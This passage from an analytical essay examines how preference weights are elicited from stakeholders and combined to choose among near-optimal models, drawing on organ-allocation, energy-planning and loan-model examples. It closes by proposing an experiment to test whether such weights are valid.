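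But the life-years rule, which uses no elicited weights, closes 77% of the gap, so most of the improvement would have been available without elicitation. The weights mainly raised transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups and slightly reduced life-years. The new policy also beats the existing one on every outcome except distance. Even quite inaccurate weights would therefore favour it, which makes its success a weak test of whether the weights are right.

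### Hypothetical outcomes or existing policies

Zilberstein and colleagues asked participants about hypothetical outcomes instead of showing them a list of policies like the one Johnston and colleagues used, partly because they wanted weights that would still be useful if the list changed. They also wanted to avoid a problem with earlier surveys on organ allocation, which had asked people how to rank patients, for example whether blood type should count for more than distance. Such questions mix up what people want the system to achieve with how to achieve it, and few people can foresee how a rule about blood type will affect survival.

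Hypothetical outcomes also make the weights easier to identify. Once researchers know the weights, they can search for a policy that nobody had thought to list.

The drawback is that people judge options they will never have. In Zilberstein and colleagues' example screen, one-year survival without a transplant is 53.5% for one option and 67.4% for the other. In the simulations, it was between 87.3% and 87.6% for every policy. Participants gave this outcome the second-highest weight, but the choice of policy hardly affects it. Applying the weights to real policies also assumes that an extra percentage point of survival is worth as much at 87% as at 53%, which nobody checked.

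Johnston and colleagues prefer simulated policies because a hospital could adopt any option on their list, so the answers led directly to a recommendation. A developer who needs a decision soon should probably use simulated policies too. One who wants weights for retraining also needs hypothetical options, and could finish with a few real ones to check that the weights still predict the person's choices.

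Informative questions are also hard to answer. In its first stage, which lasts at most 30 questions, Zilberstein and colleagues' algorithm constructs pairs of options that are equally good according to its current estimate of the person's weights. As the estimate improves, the pairs get closer to a tie for the person answering. People are most likely to pick at random or form a new preference when the options are nearly tied, so an efficient algorithm relies heavily on the least reliable answers.

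### Combining several people's weights

Zilberstein and colleagues had to turn 26 sets of weights into one, because the country can have only one policy. An average is simple, but it can hide strong disagreement by making one person's strong concern look like a small preference that everyone shares. The weight on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16. For weights that can't be negative, a spread this wide means that at least one participant gave this outcome more than 0.3.

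The energy study, *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, shows such differences by ranking its 691 near-optimal plans separately for each stakeholder. The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and about 200th for every stakeholder, so each of them preferred dozens of other plans, but it was still in the top 30% for all of them. Planners who see the separate rankings can look for a plan that nobody ranks very low. Averaging the weights first would give them a single ranking that doesn't show which stakeholders lose out.

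The option with the highest average total does the most good overall if each person's weighted total measures how good an option is for them and everyone's totals are on the same scale. People's choices don't establish a common scale. Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos also assume one when they add up the preferences of a hospital committee in *Preference Elicitation and Aggregation to Aid with Patient Triage*. They tested their method on two simulated members, and suggest that a real committee could use the recommendation as a starting point for discussion.

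The scale used for people's weights can decide which model wins. Suppose an applicant gives all her weight to wrong refusals, while a regulator gives 0.1 to wrong refusals and 0.45 each to wrong approvals and the approval gap. B is best on wrong refusals and C is best on the other two measures. Under the scoring from swing weighting, B has the higher average score, 0.55 to 0.45. But the developer could instead scale each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, as Zilberstein and colleagues do when averaging, and then C wins by 0.70 to 0.58. The second scale gives more influence to people who care about several things, and the two people's choices don't show which scale is fairer.

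People could also exaggerate how much they care about an attribute. An applicant whose true weight on wrong refusals is 0.6 can move the average further by behaving as if it were 1. Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos plan to study such incentives. Taking the median weight on each attribute would limit the effect of extreme answers, but could ignore a minority with a serious complaint.

Before combining anyone's weights, a lender might ask people how it should handle multiplicity. Meyer and colleagues (2025) surveyed lay people on this question in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*. Respondents strongly opposed using one good model and ignoring the others. They also opposed deciding at random, which counts against lotteries and against assigning each applicant to B or C by chance. A lender that lets stakeholders choose a model for stated reasons isn't ignoring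 the others, but an applicant whom C refuses and B would have approved may not see much difference between that and ignoring B.

### Consistency, prediction and validity

A person's answers are consistent if she answers a repeated question the same way. Her weights are predictive if they match her answers to new questions. They are valid if they describe what she values outside the task, including when she sees the consequences in another form and has had time to think. Elicitation cannot settle whether those values are morally right.

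The studies with real participants tested how well they could predict participants' further choices. Ali et al. and Zilberstein et al. asked participants for more comparisons on the same kind of screen, and Johnston et al. asked for one final choice. None of the studies reports repeating questions to test consistency or asking a different kind of question to test validity.

People's choices can be predicted accurately without showing what they value. If a regulator reads only the first row of the table, which lists wrong refusals, and always chooses the better figure, her choices are perfectly predictable. A developer would conclude that she cares only about wrong refusals, and her next 15 answers would fit that conclusion even if it were false.

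The order of the rows may have affected the transplant results. On the example screen, the rows run from life-years at the top to miles at the bottom, in the same order as in the table above. The average weights fall in almost the same order. Only the two disadvantaged groups are reversed, and their weights differ by just 0.01. This pattern could arise if people paid less attention to each successive row. It could also arise if the researchers listed the most important outcomes first, since most people probably do care more about survival than about distance. Shuffling the rows for each participant would show how much the order affects the weights.

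Another easy check is to translate the weights into a plain trade-off and ask people whether they accept it. Under the average weights and the ranges the researchers used, one extra life-year per heart is worth about four points of survival for patients without a transplant, or about 14 points in the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities. A participant might well reject the second trade-off, which would give the developer two conflicting answers and a reason to ask more.

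### An experiment to test validity

A fuller test could use the loan models. Researchers would recruit people who have applied for loans and randomly assign them to compare either near-optimal models or hypothetical results. They would also vary the first pair and the order of the rows. Each person would answer five of the questions twice, to measure consistency, and ten further questions, to test predictions.

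The validity test would take place two weeks later. Participants would read about particular applicants whom a model had refused or approved, including what happened to them afterwards, and hear the best case for weights unlike their own. They would then choose between two unlabelled models based on the decisions each makes, shown directly instead of in a table. The researchers would have trained one model with the participant's own weights and the other with those of a randomly chosen participant, excluding pairs that make nearly the same decisions. To make the choice matter, a credit union could agree to use one randomly selected participant's choice in a small pilot.

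If the weights mean nothing outside the original task, people should choose their own model about half the time. The trial would need about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%. The researchers should also offer a model trained with everyone's average weights. If people like that model as much as their own, the lender could skip individual elicitation.

Starting people with different pairs would help to interpret the result. Suppose people choose their own model more often, but those who started with B and C end up with very different weights from those who started with A and C. The task would then have created some of the preferences that people later stood by, and the lender should not describe them as values its customers already held.

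A separate group should choose models using assigned weights, as in the earlier example of the imaginary bank, and earn a bonus for following them. If the method failed to recover even these weights, a failure in the main groups would not be evidence about those participants' values.
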